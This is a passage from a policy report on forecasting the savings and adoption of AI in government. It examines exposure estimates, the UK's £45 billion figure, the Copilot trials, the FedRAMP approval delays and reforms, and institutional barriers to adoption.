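These results are approximate, because the business cases discount future benefits and may not treat investment costs in the same way. Some clusters have also allowed for optimism, so their figures may already include part of an overrun. The last row is probably too harsh, since most departments had not yet moved to a common system in 2016.

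An average overrun would still leave a large gain. The risk is one extreme overrun or a large shortfall in benefits. If each of the four clusters still under construction independently has a one-in-six chance of an extreme overrun, the chance of at least one is 52%. A 42% shortfall in benefits against the plan would wipe out the net gain, and both earlier rounds had larger shortfalls.

The choice of reference class affects the forecast. Company ERP projects use software similar to that of a new government centre, while earlier government centres have similar customers and rules. The tests on consumer electronics suggest using several cases rather than the one that looks most similar. A forecaster can check whether different classes give similar results and, if they do not, should widen the forecast range.

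The official who expected a chatbot to cut claims staff by 20% could use the same procedure. If similar government projects had cut staff by 5% on average, and the correlation between forecasts and results was 0.3, Lovallo and Kahneman's correction would start from 5% and add 0.3 times the difference between 20% and 5%, giving a forecast of 9.5%. If the correlation were zero, the official should predict 5%, however much the insurers had saved.

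## From automation estimates to forecasts of public savings

The official's 20% at least came from insurers that had cut staff. Most headline forecasts of what AI will save government start instead from an exposure estimate, which is the estimated share of jobs or tasks that a technology could in principle perform or speed up. The forecaster applies this share to the government workforce, multiplies by pay and reports the result as savings. This calculation doesn't require evidence that any business has saved money. Business experience comes in later, through assumptions about how much time AI saves on a task and what employers do with that time.

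### The savings chain

Written out in full, the calculation has six terms:

saving = B × E × u × t × r × k

B is the annual pay bill, and E is the exposure estimate, expressed as the share of paid time that AI could in principle save. Staff use AI for only a share u of the work it could do. A share t of the time this should save is left after they check and correct the output. Managers turn a share r of the freed time into fewer paid hours, and a share k of the resulting savings is left after the agency pays for licences, training and support. Many forecasts use only B and E, which amounts to setting the other four terms to 1.

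In an invented example, an agency has a pay bill of £100 million, AI could save 30% of its paid time, and each of the last four terms is 0.7.

| Step | Share | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the time AI could save | | £30.0m |
| Staff use AI for the work | 0.7 | £21.0m |
| The time saving survives checking and correction | 0.7 | £14.7m |
| Managers reduce paid hours | 0.7 | £10.3m |
| Money is left after costs | 0.7 | £7.2m |

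The agency saves 24% of the starting figure, although none of the four assumptions is especially pessimistic. If each share were 0.5, it would save £1.9 million, and if each were 0.9, it would save £19.7 million. Moderate uncertainty about each share therefore leads to a tenfold uncertainty about the total. The last share can also be negative, since a system can cost more than it saves, as Phoenix did.

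Multiplying averages can add a further error. Suppose half of the agency's pay goes to caseworkers and half to policy staff. AI could save caseworkers 50% of their time, but because of confidentiality rules they use it for only 40% of the work it could do. It could save policy staff 10% of their time, and they use it whenever they can. Average exposure is 30% and average use is 70%, which gives £21 million, as in the table. The correct figure is £15 million, because the caseworkers, who could save the most time, use AI the least.

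### Jobs at risk by 2030

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University set the pattern for such forecasts in *The Future of Employment* (2013). With machine learning researchers, they judged by hand whether computers could do the work of 70 occupations, and used a statistical model to extend these judgements to 702. They concluded that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation. The magazine *Governing* later listed their probabilities for occupations found mainly in the public sector.

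A probability of 0.9 in such a list means that computers will very probably be able to do the job, not that nine in ten people in the job will lose it. Neil Reichenberg, who headed an association of public personnel managers, told Governing that he saw automation more as a shift in work. The method also gives a clerk in a town hall the same probability as a clerk in a bank, so it assumes that the sector makes no difference.

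The consultancy Deloitte used its earlier work with Oxford University to forecast automation in British public services. According to Deloitte's *Automation set to transform public services* (2016), up to 861,000 public sector jobs, or 16% of the workforce, "could be automated" by 2030. Hill and Davidson (2016), in *Digital transformation ‘struggling to meet ambition’*, put the expected wage saving at £17 billion compared with 2015. That is about £19,700 per job, so Deloitte seems to have counted every job's full wage and deducted nothing for the later steps in the chain.

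Hill and Davidson wrote that the jobs "could be lost", as did HRreview's *Study says 850,000 UK public sector jobs could be lost through automation*. Deloitte's own phrase describes what a technology can do, but an employer decides whether a job is lost. The same confusion was already in the £17 billion figure, which included the wages of every job that could be automated, although a wage is saved only if the government cuts the job. In 2017, the think tank Reform similarly forecast that websites and chatbots could replace up to 90% of administrators in central government by 2030.

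Both forecasts are for 2030, but the civil service has so far grown. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had 557,825 staff in 2026, about a third more than in 2016. Brexit and the pandemic created new work, and the civil service might have grown even faster without automation, so the increase does not prove that computers could not do the jobs. The civil service is also only about a tenth of the workforce that Deloitte covered. Still, a finance ministry that had removed £17 billion from its spending plans for 2030 would now have four years to find those savings.

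Public Finance's *Masses of public sector jobs ‘could be lost to automation’* (2016) reports that Deloitte expected about 4,000 administrative posts to be left by 2030, down from 99,000 in 2001 and 87,000 in 2015. The number had been falling by less than 1% a year and would have to fall by almost 19% a year to reach Deloitte's figure. At the old rate, about 76,000 posts would remain in 2030. HRreview put administrative jobs across the public sector at 1.3 million, so the 87,000 must refer to a narrower group, and scoring the forecast properly requires knowing which one.

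### Counting tasks instead of jobs

More recent forecasters estimate exposure for each task. Ledingham and colleagues extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 British civil service job adverts published between 2018 and 2026, and had eight AI models estimate how much of each task current AI systems could perform. Weighted by salary, the exposed work came to about £7.5 billion a year, or 36% of the pay bill they studied. They describe this figure as the scale of technically exposed work, not as savings.

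Tasks are a better unit of analysis than occupations because differences between tasks within the same role accounted for 65% of the variation in exposure, while profession and grade together explained only 4%. A forecaster who gives everyone in an occupation the same score misses most of that variation.

The scores also depend on which AI model does the scoring. Ledingham and colleagues cite a study by Yin and others in which three leading models used the same scoring rules, but their average exposure figures differed by a factor of up to 3.6. Using eight models should reduce the dependence on any one model, but it won't reduce errors that all eight share.

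The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs shared technology for British departments, applied a similar method to 200,000 civil service job descriptions. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), which advises officials on how to write business cases, gives the results. GDS valued the potential at £6.3 billion a year and, unlike most forecasters, split the total into £1.1 billion of lower costs, or 5.3% of salary spending, and £5.2 billion of productivity gains, meaning time that staff could spend on something else. So even if the civil service achieved the full estimate, only 17% of it would reduce spending.

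Ledingham and colleagues found a similar proportion using a different method. They had an AI model redesign 80 civil service teams in an exercise that included cutting headcount, and the teams shrank by 6.4%. The model cut posts from junior and middle grades, so the pay bill would fall by less than 6.4%. Both the 5.3% and 6.4% cuts are hypothetical. Each is a little over a sixth of the corresponding exposure estimate, which suggests that budget savings can fall far short of a headline figure even if nothing goes wrong.

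Some evidence suggests that exposure to AI predicts lower hiring. Ledingham and colleagues measured the exposure of 949 combinations of department, profession and grade before ChatGPT's release, then followed their job adverts. In the second year after the release, there were about 10% fewer adverts for each additional standard deviation of exposure. The result held under several alternative methods, but the study did not observe whether the departments used AI. Departments may have cut administrative hiring for other reasons, and fewer adverts need not mean a smaller pay bill.

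### The £45 billion estimate

The best-known British figure comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025), which estimated that fully digitising the public sector could bring over £45 billion a year in "unrealised savings and productivity benefits", equal to 4–7% of public spending. A UK government press release shortened this to "productivity savings" and added that the sum would pay for every primary school in the country for a year. The comparison suggests that ministers could spend the whole sum elsewhere, but spendable money was only part of the review's estimate.

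A minister later explained the method in a note to a parliamentary committee, which Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* describes. Simplifying and automating work would save £36 billion on a cautious estimate and £72 billion on the upper one. Moving services to cheaper online channels would save another £4 billion, and reducing fraud and error £6 billion. The total ranges from £46 billion to £82 billion, which is probably where the 4–7% comes from.

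Most of the total therefore rests on an exposure estimate. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* describes one component of that estimate. Officials judged 62% of the work of administrative assistants, the most junior civil service grade, to be routine, and inferred that AI could do it. But routine work may still need a person, for example when a claimant who is phoned about a missing document is upset or confused.

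Officials had analysed only central government, the health service and the police, and scaled the results up to the rest of the public sector. This is another argument from analogy, since it applies results for civil servants, nurses and police officers to other workers, including teachers and care workers. The note said only that the savings would come in the long term, and that officials still had to work out the cost. A written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025) adds that the government expected a "sizable proportion" of the savings to be cashable, meaning that spending would fall, but gives no figure.

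Laura Gilbert, formerly the government's head of AI, told MPs that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess". She doubted that anyone would ever be able to announce that the government had saved the £45 billion. Without a date or an agreed way to count the savings, no result could prove the estimate wrong. Predictions that e-government would eventually transform the state had the same problem. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, pointed out to MPs that most government spending goes on salaries and infrastructure, according to Fudzilla's *UK’s £45bn AI savings claim torn to shreds in parliament* (2025). Savings on that scale would be hard to find without cutting the payroll.

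The Treasury has been more careful. When an MP asked why the £45 billion was missing from the June 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets, a minister called it "a long-term estimate of the potential benefits", according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). According to another answer on Parallel Parliament later that month, the Treasury had made no central assessment of what AI would cost and save in each public service.

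Parliament's committees have grown sceptical. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (June 2026) named hype as one of four barriers to digital government and gave the unsupported £45 billion savings figure as its example. The fraud component is in one way the most promising, because stopping a false claim saves money without changing staffing. But the Public Accounts Committee was not confident that all public bodies were ready to achieve these savings, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs*.

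The government's 2026 framework gives newer figures but doesn't present them as a revision. It puts the potential of AI and automation at £13.6 billion in health, £7.5 billion in education and £2.6 billion in the police. Adding the civil service's £6.3 billion brings the total to £30 billion. This may be lower than the original £36 billion only because the list omits local government. The split between lower costs and higher productivity matters more than this difference. If lower costs also made up 17% of the £36 billion, automation would reduce spending by about £6 billion a year, though the proportion could be quite different in hospitals and schools.

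### Trials of AI assistants in government

Exposure estimates describe what AI could do, while trials can show how much time staff save when they have it. British departments have mostly tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers the largest trial. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) looked more closely at individual tasks. DWP (2026), from the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, added a comparison with staff who did not have the tool.

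| Trial | Licences | Measure | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-government, late 2024 | 20,000 | Survey with 7,115 replies | None | 26 minutes saved per day |
| Work and Pensions, October 2024 to March 2025 | 3,549 | Survey with 1,716 replies from users | 2,535 non-users, not randomly assigned | 19 minutes saved per day |
| Business and Trade, late 2024 | 1,000 | One-week diary, 32% response | None for the diary | From 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 hours lost per task |

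The three results are not independent, because both departments also took part in the cross-government trial. None of the trials assigned all its licences at random, and all relied mainly on what staff reported.

The 26-minute figure is approximate because GDS asked users to pick a range, from under five minutes a day to over an hour, and averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes. In a March 2026 letter to the Cabinet Office, *AI efficiencies* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the Public Accounts Committee called the figure "curiously specific" and asked how officials had calculated it and whether they had allowed for licences, training and security.

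Survey respondents were also more likely to use Copilot than licence holders as a whole. Only 2% of respondents had not used it, while about 20% of all licence holders were inactive in a typical month. If inactive users saved nothing and the rest saved as much as the respondents, the average saving falls to about 21 minutes. The UK government's framework nevertheless applies the 26 minutes to all 20,000 licence holders and concludes that the trial freed the equivalent of 1,130 people working for a year. With the lower average, the figure would be about 920.

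DWP's estimate of 19 minutes is the best of these because it comes from a comparison with non-users. The analysis adjusted for factors including grade, type of job and enthusiasm for AI. However, licences went to volunteers and people their colleagues had nominated, and the department took no measurements before the trial. It also gave licences only to central office staff, not to the Jobcentre staff who meet claimants, so the trial provides little evidence about casework.

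The Department for Business and Trade measured time savings in more detail. Its staff recorded how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. Analysts then counted two kinds of time that a simple survey misses as losses, namely time spent on Copilot output that staff did not use and time spent on tasks they took on only because Copilot was available.

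| Task | Hours saved before correction | Hours saved after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | -0.5 |

Across all tasks with both figures, weighted by how often staff recorded them, the corrections remove more than half of the average saving, so t in the savings chain was below 0.5. The corrections may be too harsh, because they treat a meeting summary that nobody would otherwise have written as a pure loss, even if a colleague found it useful. But a forecaster who values time at staff pay should not count the summary as a saving either.

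The department also watched 11 people at work, six with Copilot and five without. Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, compared with almost 42 for the others, and did it better. But Copilot users were slower and less accurate at data analysis in Excel, where the diaries had shown a large saving. With so few people, individual skill could explain the differences. Still, the Excel result is a reason not to rely on people's own estimates of how long a task would have taken.

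Participants in the Australian government's Copilot trial thought the tool cut the time they spent summarising information and writing first drafts by 50% to 70%. They also reported large time savings on presentations, which they seldom made. Forecasters can't apply percentages like these to a pay bill until someone has measured how much of the working day each task takes.

### Comparison with firms

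Studies of workers outside government have found substantial productivity gains on single tasks. The UK government's framework cites one in which customer support agents with an AI tool handled 14% more inquiries per hour. In others, ChatGPT cut the time to write a business document from 27 minutes to 17, and programmers with an AI assistant finished a task in 1.2 hours instead of 2.7.

These results are compatible with the much smaller savings in the government trials. Saving 26 minutes is about 6% of a civil servant's day, which is what a 37% saving on writing would produce if such writing took up a sixth of the day. Programming takes up a larger share of a programmer's day, and public sector engineers with AI coding assistants reported saving 56 minutes a day, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament. Differences in the mix of tasks could therefore explain much of the gap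 in savings, as differences in jobs explain much of the gap in adoption.

The customer support study is the closest to the official's chatbot. Agents who handle 14% more inquiries per hour need 12% fewer hours for the same number of inquiries. Even if the benefits agency matched that result and used every hour saved to reduce staffing, it would fall short of the 20% in the official's forecast. However, the tool in the study helped people answer customers, while the official's chatbot would deal with most claimants by itself. AI systems have also improved a great deal since these studies and the Copilot trials, so today's tools could save much more time per task.

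Better tools would do more to save time on tasks than to lower public costs. Businesses can give forecasters good measurements of the time saved on particular tasks. But the survey by Yotzov and colleagues suggests that there is so far little evidence from business that employers turn this time into lower costs.

### Where the saved time goes

Seventeen people who each save 26 minutes a day free one full working day. A manager can remove a post only if sixteen of them can take over the seventeenth's work. That is realistic in a call centre, but much less so in a policy team where each person covers a different subject. The UK government's framework therefore treats time savings as staff reductions only "in extreme cases", such as a chatbot that allows a call centre to close. The official's chatbot is closer to that case than Copilot is.

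Staff in the trials mostly kept the time they saved. Users at DWP reported spending it on project delivery, strategic planning and support for senior leaders. At the Department for Business and Trade, some spent it on work they considered more valuable, while others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime. That department's evaluation found no robust evidence of higher productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. But measuring productivity was not one of the evaluation's main aims, and it collected little data on this.

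Some of the time saved may also go into supervising AI. When Ledingham and colleagues had an AI model redesign 10,000 individual roles, administration fell from 30.0% to 24.6% of working time, but checking and assurance rose from 8.7% to 14.5%, slightly more than offsetting the reduction. These were a model's proposals, and real managers might do better if they decided in advance how to use the time saved.

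Robotic process automation, in which software copies a clerk's routine keystrokes, raised the same problem before generative AI did. US federal agencies reported its benefits largely as hours of capacity created. An agency can create thousands of these hours while its budget and staffing stay the same, so they are evidence of use and perhaps of higher output, but not of savings.

A rough calculation shows how much the later steps matter. Suppose every civil servant saved 19 minutes a day, DWP's figure, which is about 4% of a 7.4-hour day. Suppose also that managers used 17% of that time to reduce staffing, in line with the GDS split. The £21.1 billion pay bill would then fall by about £160 million a year before licence costs, which is 2% of the £7.5 billion of exposed work. If newer tools saved five times as much time, the pay bill would fall by around £800 million, a worthwhile saving but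 still only about a tenth of that £7.5 billion.

Some public services do report large savings. The framework describes an AI phone system in Derby that handles 45% of calls to the council, and a system at the charity Citizens Advice Scotland that cut annual costs from £500,000 to under £30,000. The charity's advisers moved from the contact centre to frontline work. Clients presumably benefited, but if the advisers are still on the payroll, part of the saving is a transfer between budgets. These cases were also chosen as successes, so they have the same survivorship bias as the companies behind the ERP forecasts.

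### Gains that statistics may miss

Defenders of the large estimates can reply that the gains are real but nobody measures public output well enough to see them. Most public services have no market price, so when statisticians have no better measure, they use what the service costs as its output. An agency that does the same work with 10% fewer staff then appears to produce 10% less, and its measured productivity does not change. DSIT's review also found that the public sector has no consistent metrics of digital performance.

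This is a good reason not to conclude too much from the lack of visible productivity gains. If AI helps an agency issue passports two weeks sooner, travellers benefit even though the number of passports and the pay bill stay the same. The framework's suggested way to value such a gain is to multiply the days saved by what getting the passport a day earlier is worth to the applicant. Better policy advice may also be valuable, but it is even harder to price.

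Poor measurement may hide gains in quality and output, but it cannot explain why a budget has not fallen as forecast, because governments count their staff and spending. The £45 billion estimate combined both kinds of benefit, so its defenders can answer a question about budgets by pointing to better services. An agency can prevent this by forecasting the two separately and recording waiting times, error rates and staff numbers before it introduces the tool.

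## Institutional barriers as corrections to the forecast

The official in the invented example corrected for institutional barriers by adding three years, which changes only the starting date. Barriers can also change the speed of adoption, its ceiling and its effects, such as savings. In the Bass model, a later start moves the whole curve to the right, slower adoption means a lower p or q, and a lower ceiling means a lower m. The model doesn't cover savings, so they need a separate correction.

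### What each barrier changes

Annual budgets delay the start of adoption. Brookings noted that work on a US federal budget begins about 18 months before the fiscal year. An agency that learns of a tool just before this work starts can have money for it in 18 months. If it learns of the tool just afterwards, it must wait for the next round, 30 months in all. The average wait is two years, and a competition between suppliers may follow. Agencies can avoid the wait if they have uncommitted funds or the tool is cheap, so the correction applies more to a new claims system than to a few hundred licences.

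Security authorisation also delays the start, because someone has to check a supplier's computers before an agency puts its data on them. It can reduce the effect too, if suppliers respond by building a separate, weaker version for government. American cloud computing provides good measurements of this barrier, which are discussed below.

Legal duties mostly reduce the share of government work that AI can take over. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state could not stop a person's welfare payments without first holding a hearing, and that whoever decided the case had to give reasons. Software can prepare such a case but cannot hold the hearing. Suppose a benefits agency approves 70 of every 100 claims, and a refusal takes a caseworker twice as long as an approval. If AI settles the approvals and people handle the refusals, AI will handle 70% of the claims but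 only 54% of the work. Insurers also have to justify refusals, so a forecaster who uses them as the analogy should correct only for the agency's additional duties.

Old systems and scattered data slow adoption. Agencies often consider a new technology only when they replace an old system. Suppose an agency considers it immediately for a third of its systems, and at replacement for the rest, which last 15 years each. After five years it will have considered the technology for only about 56% of its systems, however good the technology is. Scattered data can also reduce the technology's effect once it is adopted. A chatbot without access to a claimant's tax record has to ask for payslips, which a caseworker then has to check.

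Pay and hiring rules slow adoption too. If government pays engineers less than firms do, or takes months to hire them, a few specialists have to review and connect every new system one at a time. No study cited here estimates how much this shortage of specialists slows adoption.

Managers may also avoid risks that would be worth taking for the agency. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of saving £1 million and a 10% chance of a public failure that costs £2 million. The agency would gain £700,000 on average. But if the finance ministry takes back any savings and the manager takes the blame for any failure, the manager gains nothing by going ahead. This delays adoption and lowers the level it eventually reaches, more so for risky uses such as deciding claims than for drafting emails.

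Finally, no rival can take clients from an agency that is slow to adopt AI. In business, a technology spreads partly because the firms that use it grow at the expense of those that don't. Suppose firms with 40% of an industry's customers use AI, and their customer numbers grow by 5% a year while those of the other firms shrink by 5%. After five years the AI users will have 52% of the customers, even if no firm has started or stopped using AI. Among government agencies, the share would still be 40%.

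| Barrier | Quantity it changes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement and annual budgets | Starting delay | 18 to 30 months in the US for tools that need new money, plus the purchase itself |
| Security authorisation | Starting delay, effect | Two to three years for a new US cloud service before the 2025 reforms |
| Legal authority, due process and reasons | Ceiling, effect | Not measured, but an agency can estimate it from its own cases |
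| Old systems and scattered data | Speed, effect | By 2014, seven US agencies had not considered cloud services for 67% of their IT investments |
| Pay and hiring rules | Speed | Not measured |
| Blame for failure, little reward for savings | Starting delay, ceiling for risky uses | Not measured |
| No competitors | Speed | Not measured (12 points over five years in the invented example) |

A forecaster needs to know the order of the steps as well as the length of each, because delays that overlap do not add up. If an agency requests money while the supplier goes through a 30-month security review, a two-year budget delay adds nothing to the total. If the agency waits until the review is over to request money, the total is four and a half years.

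### Cloud computing from 2011

Cloud computing means renting software, storage or processing power on a supplier's computers. In February 2011, the White House's *Federal Cloud Computing Strategy* called $20 billion of the government's $80 billion in IT spending "a potential target for migration". This was an exposure estimate, like those for AI. Nextgov's *Cloud efforts to get 25 percent of IT spending* (2011) turned it into a prediction by reporting that the money "will go" to cloud computing and related efforts.

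The consultancy Input was more cautious, expecting federal cloud spending to rise from $440 million in 2010 to $1.44 billion in 2015, according to E-Commerce Times' *Cloud Computing*. An Input executive said it would be "a long, long while" before annual spending reached $20 billion.

Actual spending was between the two figures. MacTech's *US federal cloud forecast shows sustained growth through 2018* (2014) reports two estimates for fiscal 2015: just under $2.9 billion from the White House Office of Management and Budget and up to $3.4 billion from IDC. If all these sources defined cloud spending the same way, Input's forecast was about half the actual figure, and $20 billion was six to seven times too high.

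Business was a better guide to what kind of cloud services agencies would buy. OMB had expected agencies to spend more on rented infrastructure than on rented software in fiscal 2014, although most industries spent more on software. By the end of that year, government spending on software was also higher, at over $1.3 billion compared with $986 million for infrastructure.

GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2014) found that cloud services at seven agencies had grown from 1% of their IT budgets in 2012 to 2% in 2014. The agencies had not considered cloud services for about two-thirds of their IT investments, largely because these were old systems that they planned to review only when replacing them. The Treasury had not assessed 189 of its 319 old systems, and four years later it still had no dates for many of them. Route Fifty's *Agencies rack up cloud savings, but better reporting needed, GAO says*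 (2019) reported that about 11% of planned IT investments at 16 agencies used cloud services by fiscal 2019. That figure is a share of investments, not spending, so it is not directly comparable with the 2%.

How far government trailed business depends on the measure. All seven agencies had adopted cloud computing by December 2011 if using any cloud service counts as adoption, but they had barely begun three years later if adoption means moving most of the IT budget. GAO compared the agencies with federal policy, not with firms, so its audits do not show how many years the agencies were behind business. eWeek's *Why Federal Government is Still Behind the Cloud Curve* reports that less than a quarter of federal systems used any cloud services after six years, but it draws on a survey sponsored by NetApp, which sells data storage and had an interest in finding a lag.

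Thirteen of the 16 agencies had saved a total of $291 million since 2014, according to GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2019), or about 0.3% of one year's federal IT spending. GAO thought the agencies were probably underreporting their savings, partly because OMB did not require them to record savings from cloud services separately. Managers can hardly get credit for savings that nobody records. In 2014, only 22 of the seven agencies' 101 cloud services had produced reported savings, but officials said they had adopted some of the others to improve services.

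### How long security approval took

Since 2012, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has provided a common security check for cloud services that US agencies use. Usually, a supplier found an agency to sponsor it and hired an outside assessor to test its system. The agency reviewed the results, the supplier fixed any problems, and the agency approved the service. FedRAMP then carried out a final review. Other agencies could reuse the work, but each still had to give its own approval.

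By late 2024, a supplier new to the programme could expect the whole process to take two to three years, according to FedRAMP (2025). The final review alone took more than a year and sometimes almost two, mostly because of the queue. Nearly 90 services were waiting and FedRAMP planned to complete 50 a year, so the last in line would wait about 22 months.

Approval was also expensive. GAO's *Cloud Security*, published in January 2024, gives cost estimates from eight suppliers, ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaging about $1.5 million. Agencies estimated their own costs at $69,000 to $400,000 for most of the services they sponsored. These figures are rough, because some suppliers included staff time or new equipment and others counted only the assessor's fee.

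A fixed cost of this kind affects which tools reach government. If a supplier makes a 20% profit on sales, it needs $7.5 million in federal sales to recover $1.5 million. A general office assistant could sell that much, but a specialised tool for checking disability claims might not, so its supplier may never apply. Hybrid corn likewise arrived late in areas that seed producers had not yet entered, but the fixed cost could keep the specialised tool out of government permanently.

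Suppliers also built separate government versions of their products. Nearly every service authorised in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was aimed at government, and FedRAMP described such versions as less effective and more expensive than the commercial ones. FedRAMP's new leaders had reason to criticise the system they were replacing, but if they were right, a forecaster should predict a smaller effect as well as a later start.

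A software trade group complained in 2023 that each significant change to an authorised service took 4 to 12 months to approve. This delay hardly matters for a payroll system that changes little, but an AI supplier may release a better model every few months. Under those rules, an agency could permanently stay at least one version behind businesses.

Many agencies used cloud services without waiting for approval. In a 2019 survey of 24 agencies, GAO found that 15 did not always use FedRAMP, and one of them used 90 cloud services that had not been through it. In early fiscal 2023, nine agencies still reported using such services. Officials said some services met special needs and others were older than the programme. A forecaster who added the full two to three years for every cloud service would therefore have underestimated actual use.

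Long reviews were not always thorough either. Dudley and Burke (2026) found in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* that FedRAMP authorised a Microsoft product despite years of doubts about its security. Microsoft had not fully explained how it protected sensitive data. Suppliers also choose and pay their own assessors. A serious breach of an approved service could bring stricter checks and longer delays.

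### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for many agencies and runs FedRAMP, which cut its final review to under 30 days by September 2025. FedRAMP completed 131 authorisations on its old route that fiscal year. By July, it had authorised more than twice as many services as in all of the previous year (GSA, 2025).

TechRadar's *The US Government is signing a whole load of cloud computing contracts* attributes the increase in authorisations to FedRAMP 20x, a new process that relies on automated security checks. But only 13 services were authorised through 20x that year, about 9% of the total, so most of the improvement must have come from changes to the old process. FedRAMP moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog, and its board told reviewers to give agencies the information they needed to judge risks instead of trying to eliminate every risk. A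 delay of more than a year largely disappeared within months, without a new law or better software.

The 30 days cover only the final review, for which Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reports a similar GSA estimate of five weeks. A supplier still has to prepare its documents and pass an assessment, so the total wait did not fall from three years to one month.

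AI products received priority in a FedRAMP 20x pilot that began on 18 November 2025. The first group of services received authorisation 108 days later, on 6 March 2026, according to FedRAMP. That group was limited to three participants, so its speed is a poor guide to what an ordinary supplier can expect.

The full reform opened five months late. In September 2025, FedRAMP expected to open the new route to everyone within six months, by the end of March 2026, for services with low or moderate security needs. It opened on 31 August 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026). Suppliers can now get an entry-level certificate, called Class A, before they have a federal customer.

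*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the AI search company Perplexity was the first to receive a full Class C certificate, the new equivalent of FedRAMP's moderate level. By November 2026, FedRAMP had also issued seven Class A certificates, and about two dozen services, including ChatGPT, had approvals from the pilot. Nearly 100 products were in the queue. Government access to AI is therefore likely to become much better, but FedRAMP does not yet have data on how much agencies use the products it approves.

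GSA also reduced the budget delay. In August 2025, it signed deals with OpenAI and Anthropic that let agencies use the companies' AI assistants for a year for one dollar. An agency needs no new appropriation to spend a dollar, so it can start immediately. However, the full price will matter at renewal, when staff may already depend on the tool. The deals could therefore bring forward organisational adoption without making long-term funding for AI easier to obtain.

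### What speeds government up

Legal mandates can speed up adoption. A law that covers the largest payers can move most of the money to a new system within a few years, as happened with electronic tax payments. Businesses have no equivalent, since a bank can encourage customers to use its app but cannot fine those who don't. If a mandate is already law, a forecaster should use its deadline and coverage instead of a curve that assumes adoption spreads by imitation.

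Orders from the top work best on things that are easy to count. Cloud First required agencies to choose three services to move to the cloud, move one by December 2011 and the other two within 18 months of the policy. All seven agencies audited in 2012 met the first two deadlines, according to the Benton Institute's *Information Technology Reform*, but two of the agencies did not plan to meet the last one. Cloud services made up only 1% of the seven agencies' IT budgets that year. The order led organisational adoption to start earlier but did much less to increase its extent.

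An order can also remove one barrier and keep another. In April 2025, OMB told agencies to remove unnecessary obstacles to AI, but the same memorandum required testing, human oversight and a way to appeal when AI is the main basis for important decisions, such as access to benefits. Adoption of AI for such decisions will therefore probably start faster, but it won't necessarily reach a higher level in the end.

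Central purchasing and shared approval save agencies from repeating each other's work. In April 2023, the 24 largest agencies had 1,478 authorisations for about 300 approved services, an average of five agencies per service. Without sharing, many of those five would have needed their own reviews. Still, approval opened each service to all 24 agencies, and only about a fifth of them used it. Usage was also uneven, with six agencies holding at least 100 authorisations each and 13 holding fewer than 50.

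Armed forces face some of the same pressure to adopt technology that market competition puts on firms, because a force that falls behind a rival may lose a war. This pressure can even lead the military to adopt a technology before firms do. In *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), the economist John Tilton estimated that the American military bought all the integrated circuits produced in the US in 1962 and 37% in 1968. Civilian firms followed as prices fell. A forecast for a defence ministry may therefore need no delay for weapons or intelligence, although the ministry's payroll system can lag as much as any other department's.

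Crises can remove legal barriers very quickly. Before the pandemic, Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, paid for video appointments mainly when patients were in rural areas. In March 2020, the government suspended most of these limits. Remote visits rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020, according to the Department of Health and Human Services. Patients were also avoiding clinics, so the rule change does not explain the whole increase. But doctors already had the technology, which suggests that the old rules had kept use far below what was possible.

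The pandemic did not speed up everything. The 24 agencies added about 257 FedRAMP authorisations a year between June 2017 and July 2019, but only about 147 a year from then until April 2023. They may have used their existing services more, which these figures do not measure. A crisis seems to help most when a tool is ready and a rule is the main obstacle. Forecasters cannot predict when the next crisis will come, so they should treat it as a separate scenario rather than add it to the expected speed of adoption.

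### Which barriers last

*Building the Virtual State* (2001), by the political scientist Jane Fountain, distinguishes objective technology, the hardware and software, from enacted technology, what officials do with it. Laws, budgets, oversight and habits influence how officials use technology, and they tend to use it in ways that leave these arrangements in place. Her theory implies that agencies will adopt tools that fit their existing responsibilities and resist those that would move staff, money or control elsewhere. E-government followed this pattern, as did British shared services, which nobody could make departments join.

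Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983) explained why organisations in the same field become alike, a process they called institutional isomorphism. Organisations adopt practices because laws or funders require them (coercive pressure), because their professions expect them (normative pressure), or because they copy respected peers when they are unsure what works (mimetic pressure). In each case, the organisation may be seeking legitimacy more than efficiency.

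This suggests that a barrier that depends on a rule can fall quickly when someone changes the rule, as FedRAMP's final review did, while one that depends on professional norms should change more slowly, as people retrain or retire. Copying for legitimacy can also speed up adoption, but mainly its visible parts. An agency can copy a neighbour's AI strategy or buy the same licences in a few months without redesigning any work. In the Bass model, the imitation coefficient q could then be high for organisational adoption while process integration has hardly begun.

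The technology, organisation and environment framework, which Tornatzky and Fleischer set out in 1990, sorts influences on adoption by where they arise, which suggests who could remove each barrier. Suppliers can fix many technical problems for every agency at once, and legislators can change the environment. Weak management and low skills have to be fixed agency by agency, so those barriers should fall sooner in some agencies than in others.

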